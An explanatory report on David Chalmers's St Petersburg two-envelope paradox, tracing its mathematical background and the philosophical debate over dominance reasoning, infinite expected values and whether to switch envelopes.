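# Chalmers's St Petersburg two-envelope paradox

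## Two envelopes and infinite expected values before 2002

The St Petersburg two-envelope paradox is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher David Chalmers combined two older puzzles to create it in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002). One is an eighteenth-century coin game whose average payout is infinite, although every possible payout is finite. The other is an argument that a person holding either of two sealed envelopes would do better with the other one. Philosophers had connected the two puzzles by 1995, when much of the mathematics behind Chalmers's version was already in place.

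### Expected value and the St Petersburg game

The expected value of a gamble is the average of the possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a coin toss pays 6 on heads and, on tails, lets the player draw at random one of two tickets, worth 0 and 20. The expected value is 1/2 × 6 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 20 = 8. A conditional expected value is the same average, recalculated as if the player knew some fact. It is 6 given heads and 10 given tails. Weighting these two values by the probabilities of heads and tails gives 8 again. This illustrates the rule of total expectation, that the overall expected value is the weighted average of the conditional ones. So if a rival gamble had an expected value above 6 given heads and above 10 given tails, the player could conclude without seeing the coin that its overall expected value exceeded 8.

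Strictly speaking, decision theorists average utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. Throughout this report, an amount x counts as x units of utility. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans 2025) makes the same simplification.

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem behind the St Petersburg game in a letter of 1713, with a die in place of the coin. The name comes from the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel Bernoulli discussed the problem in 1738. In the modern form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* states it, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n, the game pays 2^n. So the player wins 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected value is

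1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Someone who simply maximised expected value would pay any finite fee for one play, despite a 3/4 chance of winning no more than 4.

Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 replied that extra money matters less the more someone already has, which makes the game's expected utility finite. This works for the original money prizes, but if the prizes grow fast enough to offset the declining usefulness of money, the expected utility is infinite again. Modern authors therefore state the prizes in utility.

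The coin eventually lands heads with probability one, and the player then receives a finite prize. The game's expected value before the first toss is infinite, so it exceeds every prize the player could win.

### The ordinary two-envelope argument

The two-envelope puzzle is more recent than the St Petersburg paradox. Nalebuff (1989), in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, traced it to a story about neckties that Maurice Kraitchik published in 1942 and a card game in J. E. Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953). In the puzzle's usual form, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. A player receives one envelope at random, labelled A, and may swap it for the other, B, before opening either.

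One of two envelopes, A and B, contains twice as much as the other, and a player picks A blindly. If A contains x, then B contains either 2x or x/2. These possibilities look equally likely, so the average for B is 1/2 × 2x + 1/2 × x/2 = 1.25x. This is more than x, whatever x is, so apparently she should swap without looking. But if she had started with B, the same argument would have favoured swapping to A, and once she has swapped, it favours swapping back.

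The weak point is the inference from a blind choice to the claim that, whatever amount a player finds, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half of it. Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-envelope Paradox*, explain this using pairs that list the content of envelope A first. A random choice makes (2, 4) and (4, 2) equally likely, but it does not imply that (4, 8) is as likely as (4, 2), which is the comparison a player who finds 4 in A has to make.

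Suppose the smaller amount is 1, 2 or 4, with equal probability. If a player finds 2 or 4, swapping is equally likely to double or halve her money, so she gains 25 per cent on average. If she finds 1, she gains 1 for certain. But if she finds 8, she must be holding the larger amount, and she loses 4 by swapping. Weighted by their probabilities, the average gains at 1, 2 and 4 come to 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3, or 2/3, and the loss at 8 comes to 1/6 × 4, which is also 2/3. Always swapping therefore gains nothing on average. Clark and Shackel show that gains and losses cancel in the same way for every distribution with a maximum, because for each possible gain there is an equally probable loss of the same size.

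The 1.25x argument works at every amount only if there is no maximum. The problem is then the player's prior, the probabilities she assigns before she learns anything about the contents. If the amounts are powers of 2, the prior must give equal weight to the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 4}, {4, 8} and so on. Infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity, never 1, so this is an improper prior and not a probability distribution. Nalebuff credits the point to Sandy Zabell, and quotes a reader, Ian Jewitt, on a uniform distribution over all the positive integers: "Accept this and you accept anything."

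(Even odds are perfectly possible if someone fills A first and then tosses a coin to decide whether B gets double or half, which is how Nalebuff told the story. But in that case the two envelopes are not alike, and the holder of A is right to want B.)

### A proper prior that still favours swapping

Frank Jackson, Peter Menzies and Graham Oppy argued in *Analysis* in 1994 that the world's money supply is limited, so every realistic distribution of the amounts in the envelopes has a maximum. To avoid relying on a fact about money, Castell and Batens (1994) offered a proof in *The Two Envelope Paradox* that the paradoxical reasoning requires an improper prior.

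The argument for swapping requires only that the expected amount in B exceed x, the amount in A. Doubling gains x and halving loses x/2, so any probability of doubling above one third is enough, and even odds are not needed. In *The two-envelope paradox*, Broome (1995) described proper priors that meet this condition at every amount.

Dietrich and List (2005), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, state his best-known example as follows. The possible amounts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each k = 0, 1, 2, …, the pair (2^k, 2^(k+1)) has probability 2^(k-1)/3^(k+1), and so does the same pair in reverse order. This gives (1, 2) a probability of 1/6, (2, 4) a probability of 1/9 and (4, 8) a probability of 2/27, each two thirds of the one before. Counting both orders, the probabilities sum to 1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + … = 1, so the prior is proper.

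Now suppose A contains 4. The envelopes (A, B) hold (4, 8) with probability 2/27 or (4, 2) with probability 3/27, so B contains 8 with probability 2/5 and 2 with probability 3/5. B is more likely to contain the smaller amount, but its expected value is 2/5 × 8 + 3/5 × 2 = 4.4. The odds are the same for every amount above 1 in A, so B's expected value is always 11/10 of that amount. If A contains 1, B must contain 2.

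| Amount x in A | Probability of x | Average for B, given x | x times its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 5/18 | 2.2 | 5/9 |
| 4 | 5/27 | 4.4 | 20/27 |
| 8 | 10/81 | 8.8 | 80/81 |

The last column lists the first terms of the sum for A's expected value. After 5/9, each term is 4/3 of the one before, so the sum grows without limit and eventually grows faster than the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... in the St Petersburg game. B has the same distribution as A, so its expected value is also infinite.

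Every prior that produces the paradox has an infinite expected value, not just Broome's. Ackermans proves that the average for B exceeds x at every x exactly when each possible value of the smaller amount is more than half as probable as the value half its size. The amounts double while the probabilities fall by less than half, so their products keep growing and the expected value must be infinite. The probabilities can still add up to 1 if they shrink quickly enough. Any constant ratio between 1/2 and 1 meets both conditions, and Broome's is 2/3. Nalebuff had already described a prior with a ratio of about 0.71 and had dismissed its infinite expected utility as a "monstrous hypothesis".

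Broome also gave an example in which the amounts vary continuously. For this example, the formula in *The Two-envelope Problem* (2015) gives an average gain from swapping that is positive for every amount x but always less than two thirds of a unit. So the puzzle doesn't depend on the gain growing in proportion to x.

### Chalmers's manuscript of 1994

Chalmers had reached much the same conclusion before Broome's paper appeared. He learned of the puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter in 1988, and later wrote up the answer he had reached then in an unpublished manuscript, *The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers 1994). He thought the limited money supply was irrelevant, since a distribution without a maximum is possible in principle and that is enough to raise the problem. He also found the mistake in Castell and Batens's proof.

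In that proof the amounts can be any positive number, and a density g describes how probability spreads over the smaller of the two. Given that A contains n, Castell and Batens took the odds that B is double rather than half to be g(n) to g(n/2). Chalmers noticed a missing factor of 2. If A lies in a narrow band around n, then either the smaller amount lies in that same band, or it lies in a band around n/2 which is only half as wide. The correct odds are 2g(n) to g(n/2). With a smaller amount spread evenly between 0 and 1000, for example, a player who finds about 100 should think 200 twice as likely as 50. (The factor belongs to continuous amounts only. Broome's powers of 2 have no bands around them, and there the odds are just the ratio of two probabilities.)

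Whether the proof works depends on that factor. On Castell and Batens's odds, swapping raises the expected amount at every n only if the density keeps more than half its height each time n doubles. The interval from 2 to 4 then holds at least as much probability as the interval from 1 to 2, the interval from 4 to 8 holds at least as much as that, and so on, so the total is infinite. On the corrected odds, the density only has to keep more than a quarter of its height at each doubling, and many proper densities do. Chalmers's example is x^(-1.5), set to zero below some lower limit and scaled so that the total is 1. Just above that limit, B is certain to be the double. At larger n, the odds on the double are 1 to √2, a probability of about 41 per cent, and the expected value of B is about 1.12n. The uncorrected odds would have given 0.89n, which favours keeping A.

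Chalmers's density has an infinite expected value too, and he proved that the puzzle cannot arise without one. For the strongest form of the puzzle, the rule of total expectation is enough to show this. If B's average exceeded x for every amount x in A, and the expected values were finite, B's overall expected value would exceed A's, but the two are equal by symmetry. Chalmers's proof is more general. It shows that when the expected value is finite, the expected gains from swapping at some amounts and the losses at others average out to zero. He weights the expected gain at each x by the density of finding x in A. The possible doublings then contribute the integral of 2x·g(x)/4, and the possible halvings subtract the integral of (x/2)·g(x/2)/4. Substituting y for x/2 shows that the two integrals are equal, so they cancel if they are finite. If they are infinite, their difference is undefined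 and the proof does not apply.

He called the infinite case "merely counterintuitive". Two infinite expected values can each be 1.12 times the other without contradiction, although two finite positive numbers cannot. When the expected value is infinite, any finite amount the player finds will be disappointing, much as in the St Petersburg game.

This arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't help the player choose. Before opening A, she can work out that she will prefer B whatever she finds, because B's expected value will be finite and higher than the amount in A, such as 4.4 compared with 4. Either she should choose B without opening A, which is absurd because the envelopes are alike, or some seemingly safe principle of choice is unsound. Broome judged in 1995 that nobody had solved the paradox satisfactorily. Clark and Shackel later produced a distribution in which even the average of these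 expected gains from switching, taken over all the amounts A might contain, is finite.

Chalmers came to agree that his manuscript had not fully resolved the paradox. In a headnote, he explains that he held it back from publication partly because it resolves the "numerical" paradox but not the "decision-theoretic" one. In a footnote published in 2002, he again conceded that the earlier discussion "does not get to the bottom" of the matter.

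## Chalmers's game of 2002 and his diagnosis

The unsolved part of the puzzle was now how B could be the better choice whatever A contains, when the two envelopes are alike. Chalmers approached it through a game based on the St Petersburg game, which pays 2^n if the first heads comes on toss n. The prize from one play goes into envelope A. The prize from a second, independent play goes into B, so neither amount is set by doubling or halving the other. A player receives A and may keep it or switch to B.

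Chalmers set out the argument for switching in four steps, which he numbered from zero:

- (0) Before the player looks, both envelopes have an infinite expected value.
- (1) If she knew that A contained x, the expected value of B would still be infinite, whatever x is.
- (2) So whatever x is, she would expect to gain by switching if she knew that A contained it.
- (3) So she should switch.

Suppose A contains 8. B contains more only if its first three tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1/8. It contains the same amount with probability 1/8 and less with probability 3/4. The possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, add up to 1/2 × 6 + 1/4 × 4 = 4. A prize of 16 would gain her 8 with probability 1/16, which contributes 1/2 to her expected gain. A prize of 32 contributes 3/4, a prize of 64 contributes 7/8, and later contributions approach 1. The first five contributions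 outweigh the losses, and all of them together add up to infinity. So her expected gain from switching is infinite, although she would end up with less three times out of four.

In Broome's case the amount in A is evidence about B, which must contain either double or half of it. Here the two plays are independent, so opening A tells the player nothing about B. Nobody can suspect an improper prior either, because the probabilities are just 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. And where Broome's player expected to gain a tenth of most amounts she might find, Chalmers's player expects an infinite gain at every amount. Before she looks, though, B is as likely to contain less than A as to contain more. (Each has a probability of 1/3, and so does a tie.)

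Chalmers accepted steps (0) to (2) and rejected the inference from (2) to (3). Switching is in effect a second play of the same game. Every prize is finite and the game's expected value is infinite, so a player who has seen her prize can always improve her expected value by playing again. But it doesn't follow that she should play again before she has seen it.

### Two principles that fail

Event-wise dominance is the principle that if you prefer one option given each event in a set of exclusive and exhaustive events, you should prefer it overall. For example, someone who would rather take the train whether it rains or stays dry should prefer the train even without knowing the weather. Chalmers stated the principle for an unknown quantity C, saying that an option preferable given every value of C is preferable overall. If C is the amount in A in his game, the player prefers B given every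 value of C, so she should prefer B overall. But if C is the amount in B, she should prefer A by the same principle. Chalmers concluded that the principle is false unless it is restricted.

Chalmers drew a parallel conclusion about probability. We cannot infer that the expected value of a quantity D, E(D), is positive from the fact that its conditional expected value given that C is x, E(D | C = x), is positive for every x. For example, the gain from switching, B − A, has infinite expected value given any amount in A, but its overall expected value, E(B − A), is undefined. This inference is closely related to a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* calls expectation conglomerability: if one option has the higher expected utility given every possible outcome, it has the higher expected utility overall.

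Ackermans spells out what "undefined" means here. To find the expected value of a quantity that can be positive or negative, one adds up the weighted gains and the weighted losses separately, then subtracts the losses from the gains. If only the gains are infinite, the expected value is plus infinity, and if only the losses are, it is minus infinity. If both are infinite, the subtraction has no defined result, so the expected value does not exist. The principle implies that E(B − A) is positive, and Chalmers refuted it by showing that E(B − A) is undefined, not that the player should expect to lose or break even by switching.

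Refuting expectation conglomerability takes only mathematics, but refuting event-wise dominance also requires the premise that a player who has seen x rationally ought to prefer B because B's expected value is infinite. Chalmers took this premise for granted, and anyone who denies it can still accept event-wise dominance.

### How the same sum favours both envelopes

The trouble comes from how the gains and losses add up. Suppose A contains 2^m and B contains 2^n. This has probability 1/2^m × 1/2^n, and switching gains 2^n − 2^m. Multiplying the probability by the gain gives 1/2^m − 1/2^n, so the contributions to the expected gain from switching are as follows.

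| | B = 2 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 7/16 | … |
| A = 4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/16 | … |
| A = 8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | 0 | 1/16 | … |
| A = 16 | −7/16 | −3/16 | −1/16 | 0 | … |

The entries in the row for A = 4 rise towards 1/4, so they add up to infinity, as they do in all the other rows. The entries in the column for B = 4 fall towards −1/4, so they add up to minus infinity, as they do in all the other columns. Any square block that starts in the top left corner adds up to zero, because each entry has a mirror image across the diagonal with the opposite sign.

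Reasoning from each possible amount in A means adding up the table by rows, each of which gives a gain, while reasoning from each possible amount in B means adding it up by columns, each of which gives a loss. If either the gains or the losses had a finite total, the order of addition would make no difference. Here both totals are infinite, so the result depends on the order. Chalmers concluded that dominance reasoning should be expected to fail whenever a sum is unstable in this way.

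The philosopher of science John Norton had already explained the ordinary two-envelope puzzle this way in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us* (1998). He compared it to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 if one brackets the terms in pairs from the start, and 1 if one leaves the first term outside the brackets. He also proved that in every symmetrical puzzle of this type, one can divide the possibilities into groups that each favour switching. One groups each loss with enough gains to outweigh it, and the gains never run out because their total is infinite.

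Norton also described what would happen over many games, using a family of distributions like Broome's. If a player looks only at the games in which she found 16, her average gain from swapping settles to a positive figure. The same is true for 32 and every other amount above the minimum (at the minimum she gains every time). But her average over all the games never settles, because rare, enormous gains or losses keep shifting it. For any range around zero, however wide, the average over a long enough run is more likely than not to fall outside it.

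Chalmers held that his diagnosis "applies equally to the original two-envelope paradox". His own game doesn't settle whether it does, because a false principle can still give the right answer in some cases. But Broome's distribution has the same defect. The weighted gains from doubling are 1/6, 2/9, 8/27 and so on, each 4/3 of the one before, and the weighted losses from halving are the same numbers. Grouping them by the amount in A gives 1/6 + (2/9 − 1/6) + (8/27 − 2/9) + …, where every group is positive, while grouping them by the amount in B makes every group negative.

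### What a cap on the prizes does

In his teaching text *Paradoxes For Probability*, Norton describes a St Petersburg game with a maximum number of tosses, which pays nothing if none of them lands heads. Suppose the maximum is 20 and each envelope holds the prize from a separate play. Each of the 20 possible prizes contributes 1 to the expected value, so an unopened envelope is worth 20. A player who looks in A should switch if she finds 16 or less, but keep A if she finds 32 or more, because switching would then lose money on average.

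If she switches without looking, she gives up large amounts as well as small ones. Her expected gains are 18 × 1/2 when A contains 2, 16 × 1/4 when it contains 4, 12 × 1/8 when it contains 8 and 4 × 1/16 when it contains 16. These add up to 14.75, plus a tiny amount for when A is empty. The expected losses at 32, 64 and so on up to 1,048,576 add up to exactly the same total. The top prize alone contributes nearly 1 to the losses, although she has less than one chance in a million of finding it.

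Raising the cap makes the losses rarer, and they still cancel the gains.

| Maximum number of tosses | Expected value of B | Smallest amount worth keeping | Approximate chance of finding at least that much | Total expected gains, equal to total expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 1 in 16 | 14.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 128 | 1 in 64 | 92.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1 in 512 | 989 |
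| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 524,288 | 999,979 |

With a cap of a million tosses, the player will almost certainly find an amount she should trade for B. Event-wise dominance still gives her no reason to switch without looking, because she should keep some amounts. Without a cap, she should trade every possible amount, and a calculation that goes through the amounts in A one by one never reaches the losses that cancel the gains in the capped game.

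The statistician Richard Gill thinks that expected value is useless even when a distribution is capped, if the cap is high enough. In *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, Gill (2021) imagines capping a paradoxical distribution so far out that even a million draws would hardly ever reach the cap. All the expected values are then finite, and switching raises the player's expected value for nearly every amount they might find. He calls this gain "illusory" because even the average of a huge number of draws would fall far short of the expected value.

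The last row of the table is an example of this. Norton, following the probabilist William Feller, estimates that 2^n plays of the St Petersburg game pay about n per play. A million plays is roughly 2^20, so they would average about 20 each. Yet a player who found 1,024 and went by expected value would swap it for an envelope supposedly worth a million.

This is a good reason not to bet real money on such calculations. But it assumes that expected values matter because they approximate long-run averages, and a theorist who defines utility by preferences between single gambles need not accept that. It also does not answer Chalmers's question, because the capped game contains no paradox to explain.

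### How far the principles still hold

Chalmers's solution to the original puzzle depends on whether the expected amount in the envelopes is finite. If it is finite, the premises are false, because for some values of x, a player who knew that A contained x would not expect to gain by switching. If it is infinite, the premises can be true, but the inference from them is invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same answer and traces the invalid inference to expectation conglomerability.

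Chalmers left open how much of the two principles survives. He suggested that they may hold when the expected values are finite and the sums converge absolutely, which means that the sums would still be finite if every loss counted as a gain. He set aside cases like Newcomb's problem, in which the unknown quantity is not independent of the player's choice. He suspected that weaker restrictions would be enough, and called finding the weakest "an important open question".

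For the principle about expected values, the rule of total expectation gives an answer. Suppose C has a finite or countably infinite number of possible values, and E(D) is defined, even if it is infinite. Then the order of adding makes no difference, and

E(D) = P(C = x₁) × E(D | C = x₁) + P(C = x₂) × E(D | C = x₂) + …

where P stands for probability. If every conditional expected value is positive, every term is positive, and so is the total. If E(D) is undefined, it is not positive, and the principle fails. So when every conditional expected value is positive, the principle holds in exactly those cases where E(D) is defined.

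This works for the expected value of a difference, which is how Chalmers stated the principle. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia compares two expected utilities, and it fails more often. Suppose option X pays the prize from one play of the St Petersburg game and option Y pays twice that same prize. Y is better however the coin lands, but X and Y both have infinite expected utility, so Y's is not higher. The expected value of Y − X is plus infinity, which correctly favours Y.

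Event-wise dominance is about preferences, and restricting it to cases with defined expected values looks too strict for them. If someone adds 1 to envelope B in Chalmers's game, E(B − A) is still undefined, but B now seems clearly better, since it offers the same chances of the same prizes plus a bonus. Suppose the player also knows that someone has tossed an unrelated coin. She would prefer B whether it landed heads or tails, so surely she should prefer B. But if she reasoned from each possible amount in B instead, she would still end up preferring A. A good restriction would have to allow the argument from the coin and exclude the argument from the amounts in B.

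Ackermans sees some merit in the idea that dominance reasoning fails when E(B − A) is undefined, but doubts that the principle is valid at all. For someone who maximises expected value, the principle is valid whenever the expected difference is defined, because it then follows from the law of total expectation. He also writes that in the ordinary puzzle E(B − A) is undefined if and only if B has the higher expected value at every amount in A. If B has the higher expected value at every amount, E(B − A) is indeed undefined, but the converse is false. Suppose a single St Petersburg play fixes the smaller amount, and the other envelope holds double that. A player who finds 4 or more then has a one in three chance of doubling it by switching and a two in three chance of halving it, so on average she breaks even. Yet E(B − A) is undefined, because the probability-weighted gains and losses each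 add up to infinity.

### Earlier versions of the diagnosis

Chalmers claimed little originality beyond the example. In a closing note he acknowledged that James Dreier's then-forthcoming paper *Boundless Good* discussed the breakdown of dominance reasoning, that Norton discussed something close to the false principle about expected values, and that Clark and Shackel discussed absolute convergence. Norton had summed up the puzzle as "a failure of dominance of expectation".

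Norton had published a game with the same structure in an endnote. A player and a casino each draw marbles from an urn that starts with one white and one black marble. They put each black marble back and add another black one, and the score is the number of draws it takes to get the white one. A score of n has a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)), so the average score is infinite. If the loser pays the winner the winner's score, the player's expected gain is infinite whatever the casino has scored, although the rules treat both sides alike. (The endnote has the winner paying the loser, but its calculations work only if the loser pays the winner.) Norton kept this version out of his main text "in fear of unnecessary entanglement with the St Petersburg paradox".

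Rawling's *Perspectives on a Pair of Envelopes* (1997), one of two papers from that year that Chalmers did not mention, had described the puzzle as a breakdown of dominance over infinitely many events when expected utility is infinite. Rawling added that finite utilities do not always prevent such a breakdown. Under the standard axiom of countable additivity, the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Without that axiom, dominance can fail even if utility is bounded and there are only finitely many possible consequences.

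The other paper was Arntzenius and McCarthy's *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations* (1997). Ackermans credits them with the same objection to inferring a higher overall expected value from higher conditional ones. They also described a case, quoted by the philosopher Jeff Speaks in a 2008 course handout, that raises a problem for step (2) itself. An immortal person in Purgatory values a day in Heaven at 1, a day in Purgatory at 0 and a day in Hell at −1. God lets her play a St Petersburg game for days in Heaven, and she wins some finite number. The next morning he offers her another play if she gives up all the days she has won and spends that day in Hell. The new play has an infinite expected value, so she accepts. He makes the same offer every morning, she accepts every time, and she spends eternity in Hell. She always knows what she has won before she decides, so her mistake,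 if she makes one, does not involve dominance reasoning.

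## Whether to switch before looking: the dispute of 2000 to 2005

Chalmers's diagnosis removes the player's reason for switching before she looks, but it doesn't give her a reason to be indifferent. An expected gain of zero would give her one, but the expected gain from switching is undefined. Either something else must justify the obvious verdict that the envelopes are equally good, or she has to admit that she cannot compare them. Three pairs of philosophers argued about this in the journal *Mind* between 2000 and 2005.

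### Three averages from one distribution

Clark and Shackel held that the expected gain does have a correct value, which is zero. They used an ordinary doubling puzzle with a carefully chosen prior. Let p_n be the probability that A contains 2^n and B contains 2^(n+1). The reverse order has the same probability. They set p_0 = 1/12 and, for every n from 1 upwards,

p_n = 1/2 × (p_(n−1) + (1/4)^n)

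This gives p_1 = 1/6, p_2 = 11/96 and p_3 = 25/384. Counting both orders, the probabilities add up to 1.

| Amount x in A | Probability of x | Average for B, given x | Expected gain from switching | Gain times probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 2 | 1 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 9/32 | 4.44 | 0.44 | 1/8 |
| 8 | 23/128 | 8.35 | 0.35 | 1/16 |

The entries in the last column halve from the second row on, so the column adds up to 1/12 + 1/2 = 7/12. In Broome's example the same column adds up to infinity, and a sceptic could dismiss the puzzle for that reason. Here the average is finite, although the expected value of each envelope is still infinite.

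But 7/12 is the result of one way of grouping the outcomes. When the envelopes hold 1 and 2, switching contributes a gain of 1/12 in one order and a loss of 1/12 in the other. For 2 and 4 the figure is 1/3, for 4 and 8 it is 11/24, and the figures rise towards 7/12. Grouping by the amount in A gives

1/12 + (1/3 − 1/12) + (11/24 − 1/3) + … = 7/12

At every stage the running total includes one gain but not yet its matching loss. Grouping by the amount in B reverses all the signs and gives −7/12. Grouping by the total in the two envelopes pairs each gain with its matching loss, so every group is zero and so is the sum.

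Clark and Shackel argued that only the last grouping is faithful to the set-up. An infinite sum is by definition the limit of its running totals, and a running total that counts (4, 8) should also count (8, 4), because the two are equally probable. When the terms are grouped by A or by B, the running total at every stage counts some pairs without their reverses.

### Whether symmetry can do the work

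Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, replied that decision theory simply does not rank switching against keeping before the player looks. An expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, and it exists only if the sum converges absolutely. The sum for B − A doesn't, because the gains alone, 1/12 + 1/3 + 11/24 + …, are infinite. Clark and Shackel's three figures come from averaging within groups of outcomes and then averaging the averages. Meacham and Weisberg thought that anyone who lets such figures guide a choice is proposing a new decision theory and owes a defence of it. (They misprint the index in the rule for p_n, as Clark and Shackel themselves do in a later passage, but their argument doesn't depend on it.)

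They also thought that the appeal to symmetry assumed its conclusion. Everyone agrees that each outcome and its mirror image should both appear somewhere in the infinite sum, and they do appear in all three groupings. Requiring them to appear in the same term guarantees an answer of zero, and nobody who favoured another grouping would accept that requirement. If symmetry is reason enough to treat the envelopes alike, the player can conclude directly that they are equally good, and the calculation is an "unmotivated mathematical epicycle".

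Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, answered that an average of conditional expected values is an ordinary expected value, and that calculating it by conditioning is a standard technique. They added that an expected utility exists if its sum converges, even if it does not converge absolutely. The usual definition, however, requires absolute convergence, because a sum that converges without converging absolutely depends on the order of its terms, and a gamble's outcomes have no particular order.

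They were right that 7/12 is an expected value, but Ackermans points out that it is the expected value of a later expectation, not of the gain. Before opening A, the player can predict that she will expect to gain 1 if she finds 1 or 2, about 0.44 if she finds 4, and so on. The average of these expectations, weighted by their probabilities, is 7/12, but it doesn't follow that she should switch now.

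The other two figures can be read in a similar way. Suppose someone is about to tell her the total. She might learn that the envelopes hold 4 and 8, but she wouldn't know which was which, so she would expect to gain nothing by switching. If someone is about to tell her the amount in B, she can predict that she will expect to lose by switching, and 7/12 is the average of those losses. So all three figures are correct, each for different information. If the gain itself had an expected value, all three would have to equal it. It has none, so there is no need to choose between them.

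### Filling envelope A first

Clark and Shackel relied on a variant of the game to defend their grouping. Someone fills A first, putting in 1 with probability p_0 and any larger amount 2^n with probability p_(n−1) + p_n, then puts half or double that amount into B, with odds of p_(n−1) to p_n (if A contains 1, B gets 2). Clark and Shackel said that switching from A to B is always rational in this variant and gains 7/12 on average. In their reply, they challenged Meacham and Weisberg to explain why grouping by the total gives the right answer in the original game but grouping by the amount in A does so in the variant.

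However, the two games have the same probabilities. In the variant, A contains 4 with probability 9/32, and if it does, B contains 8 with probability 11/27. Multiplying these gives 11/96 for (4, 8). A contains 8 with probability 23/128, and if it does, B contains 4 with probability 44/69, which also gives 11/96 for (8, 4). Every other pair is likewise as probable as its reverse. B therefore offers the same prizes as A with the same probabilities, just as in the original. The envelopes in Nalebuff's coin-toss story were not alike in this way.

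The conclusion that switching is rational in the variant must therefore depend on which envelope someone filled first. If they had filled B first and worked out A from it, the same reasoning would favour A. A computer could generate the pairs in either order, or draw both amounts at once, and nobody could tell from the results, however many, which method it had used.

Clark and Shackel accepted that causal order matters, and compared the case to Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if and only if she predicted that the player would take it alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the large sum is there, but does not cause it to be there. Many philosophers conclude that the player should consider what her choice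 causes and take both boxes. Clark and Shackel admitted that the analogy is inexact, and I think the difference matters because the decision to switch envelopes is not evidence about what is in them. A player who cares only about how much she gets has no evident reason to care which envelope came first.

### After she has looked

Clark and Shackel also denied that looking makes a difference, unless the player finds 1 and knows that B contains 2. Suppose she finds 4 in their game. B then contains 2 with probability 16/27 and 8 with probability 11/27, an average of 4.44. Every quantity in this gamble is finite and defined. Meacham and Weisberg said that under standard decision theory she should clearly switch, and that Chalmers had shown why this is consistent with not wanting to switch beforehand.

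Clark and Shackel imagined thousands of games in which a player looks and then pays a fee to switch. The fee is a quarter of her expected gain, or 1 if she finds 1. They argued that always switching would probably lose her money, and increasingly so as the games went on. A loss is more likely than a profit, because the gains and losses from switching are symmetrical and she pays the fees on top. But playing more games would not make a loss close to certain because, as in the long runs that Norton described, her average result never settles.

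Meacham and Weisberg objected that a long-run average over all amounts is irrelevant to someone who knows which amount she has. Clark and Shackel replied that the question is still about which policy to follow. In their distribution, if switching has a positive expected gain at one amount above 1, it has a positive expected gain at all of them. They said the average gain would then have to be positive. Since the correct average is zero, they concluded that the expected gain at each amount above 1 must be zero too. Their argument relies on the inference from conditional to overall expected values that Chalmers had refuted. Their conclusion also contradicts the arithmetic for a player who finds 4.

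### Other ways to value the swap

Two later theories assign values to some gambles that have no ordinary expected value. The first, Colyvan's relative expectation theory of 2008, does not assign zero or any other value to B − A, either for Clark and Shackel's envelopes or for Chalmers's. The theory, which Meacham sets out and extends in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, subtracts one option's payoff from the other's in every state, weights the differences by their probabilities and adds them up. It ranks a St Petersburg game with a bonus of 1 above the same game without the bonus, because the difference is 1 however the coin lands. But it gives a value only when the sum does not depend on the order of adding, and the sum for B − A does. Meacham notes that the theory also gives no verdict in a similar case merely because two games use different coins.

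The second theory, which Easwaran (2008) proposed in *Strong and weak expectations*, is based on the average payout over many plays. A gamble has a weak expectation if the average becomes ever more likely to lie close to a particular value as the number of plays grows. By a standard theorem, this requires that x times the probability of a gain or loss of at least x shrink to zero as x grows. In Chalmers's game the product approaches 2 as x increases through the powers of 2, and in Clark and Shackel's it approaches 7/3. So B − A has no weak expectation in either game.

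No choice of prior for a doubling puzzle avoids this. Switching is favourable at every amount only if the weighted gains (1/12, 1/3, 11/24 and so on in Clark and Shackel's case) keep rising, and then the product cannot shrink to zero. Clark and Shackel described a prior whose weighted gains after the first are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Under that prior, B − A has a weak expectation of zero, although its ordinary expected value is undefined. But a player who finds 4 or more should keep it.

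In 2014 Easwaran proposed ignoring all gains and losses above some limit, calculating the expected value of what remains, and then raising the limit. By symmetry, this always gives zero for B − A. But Easwaran's theory has a further condition, which B − A fails, to ensure that adding a constant to every payoff raises the value by that constant. Adding 0.1 to B − A in Clark and Shackel's game stops the result from converging as the limit rises. The result is about 0.1 for some limits and about 0.1 − 7/12 for others, because a limit can fall between a slightly enlarged gain and the slightly reduced loss that used to cancel it.

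### Indifference without expected values

Dietrich and List thought that the player doesn't need an expected gain to decide whether to switch. Since only a gamble's payoffs and their probabilities matter in standard decision theories, they proposed an indifference principle: if two gambles have the same probability of paying each amount, one should be indifferent between them. Envelopes A and B meet this condition in Broome's example, which Dietrich and List used, and in Chalmers's game. So by their principle, the player should be indifferent before she looks.

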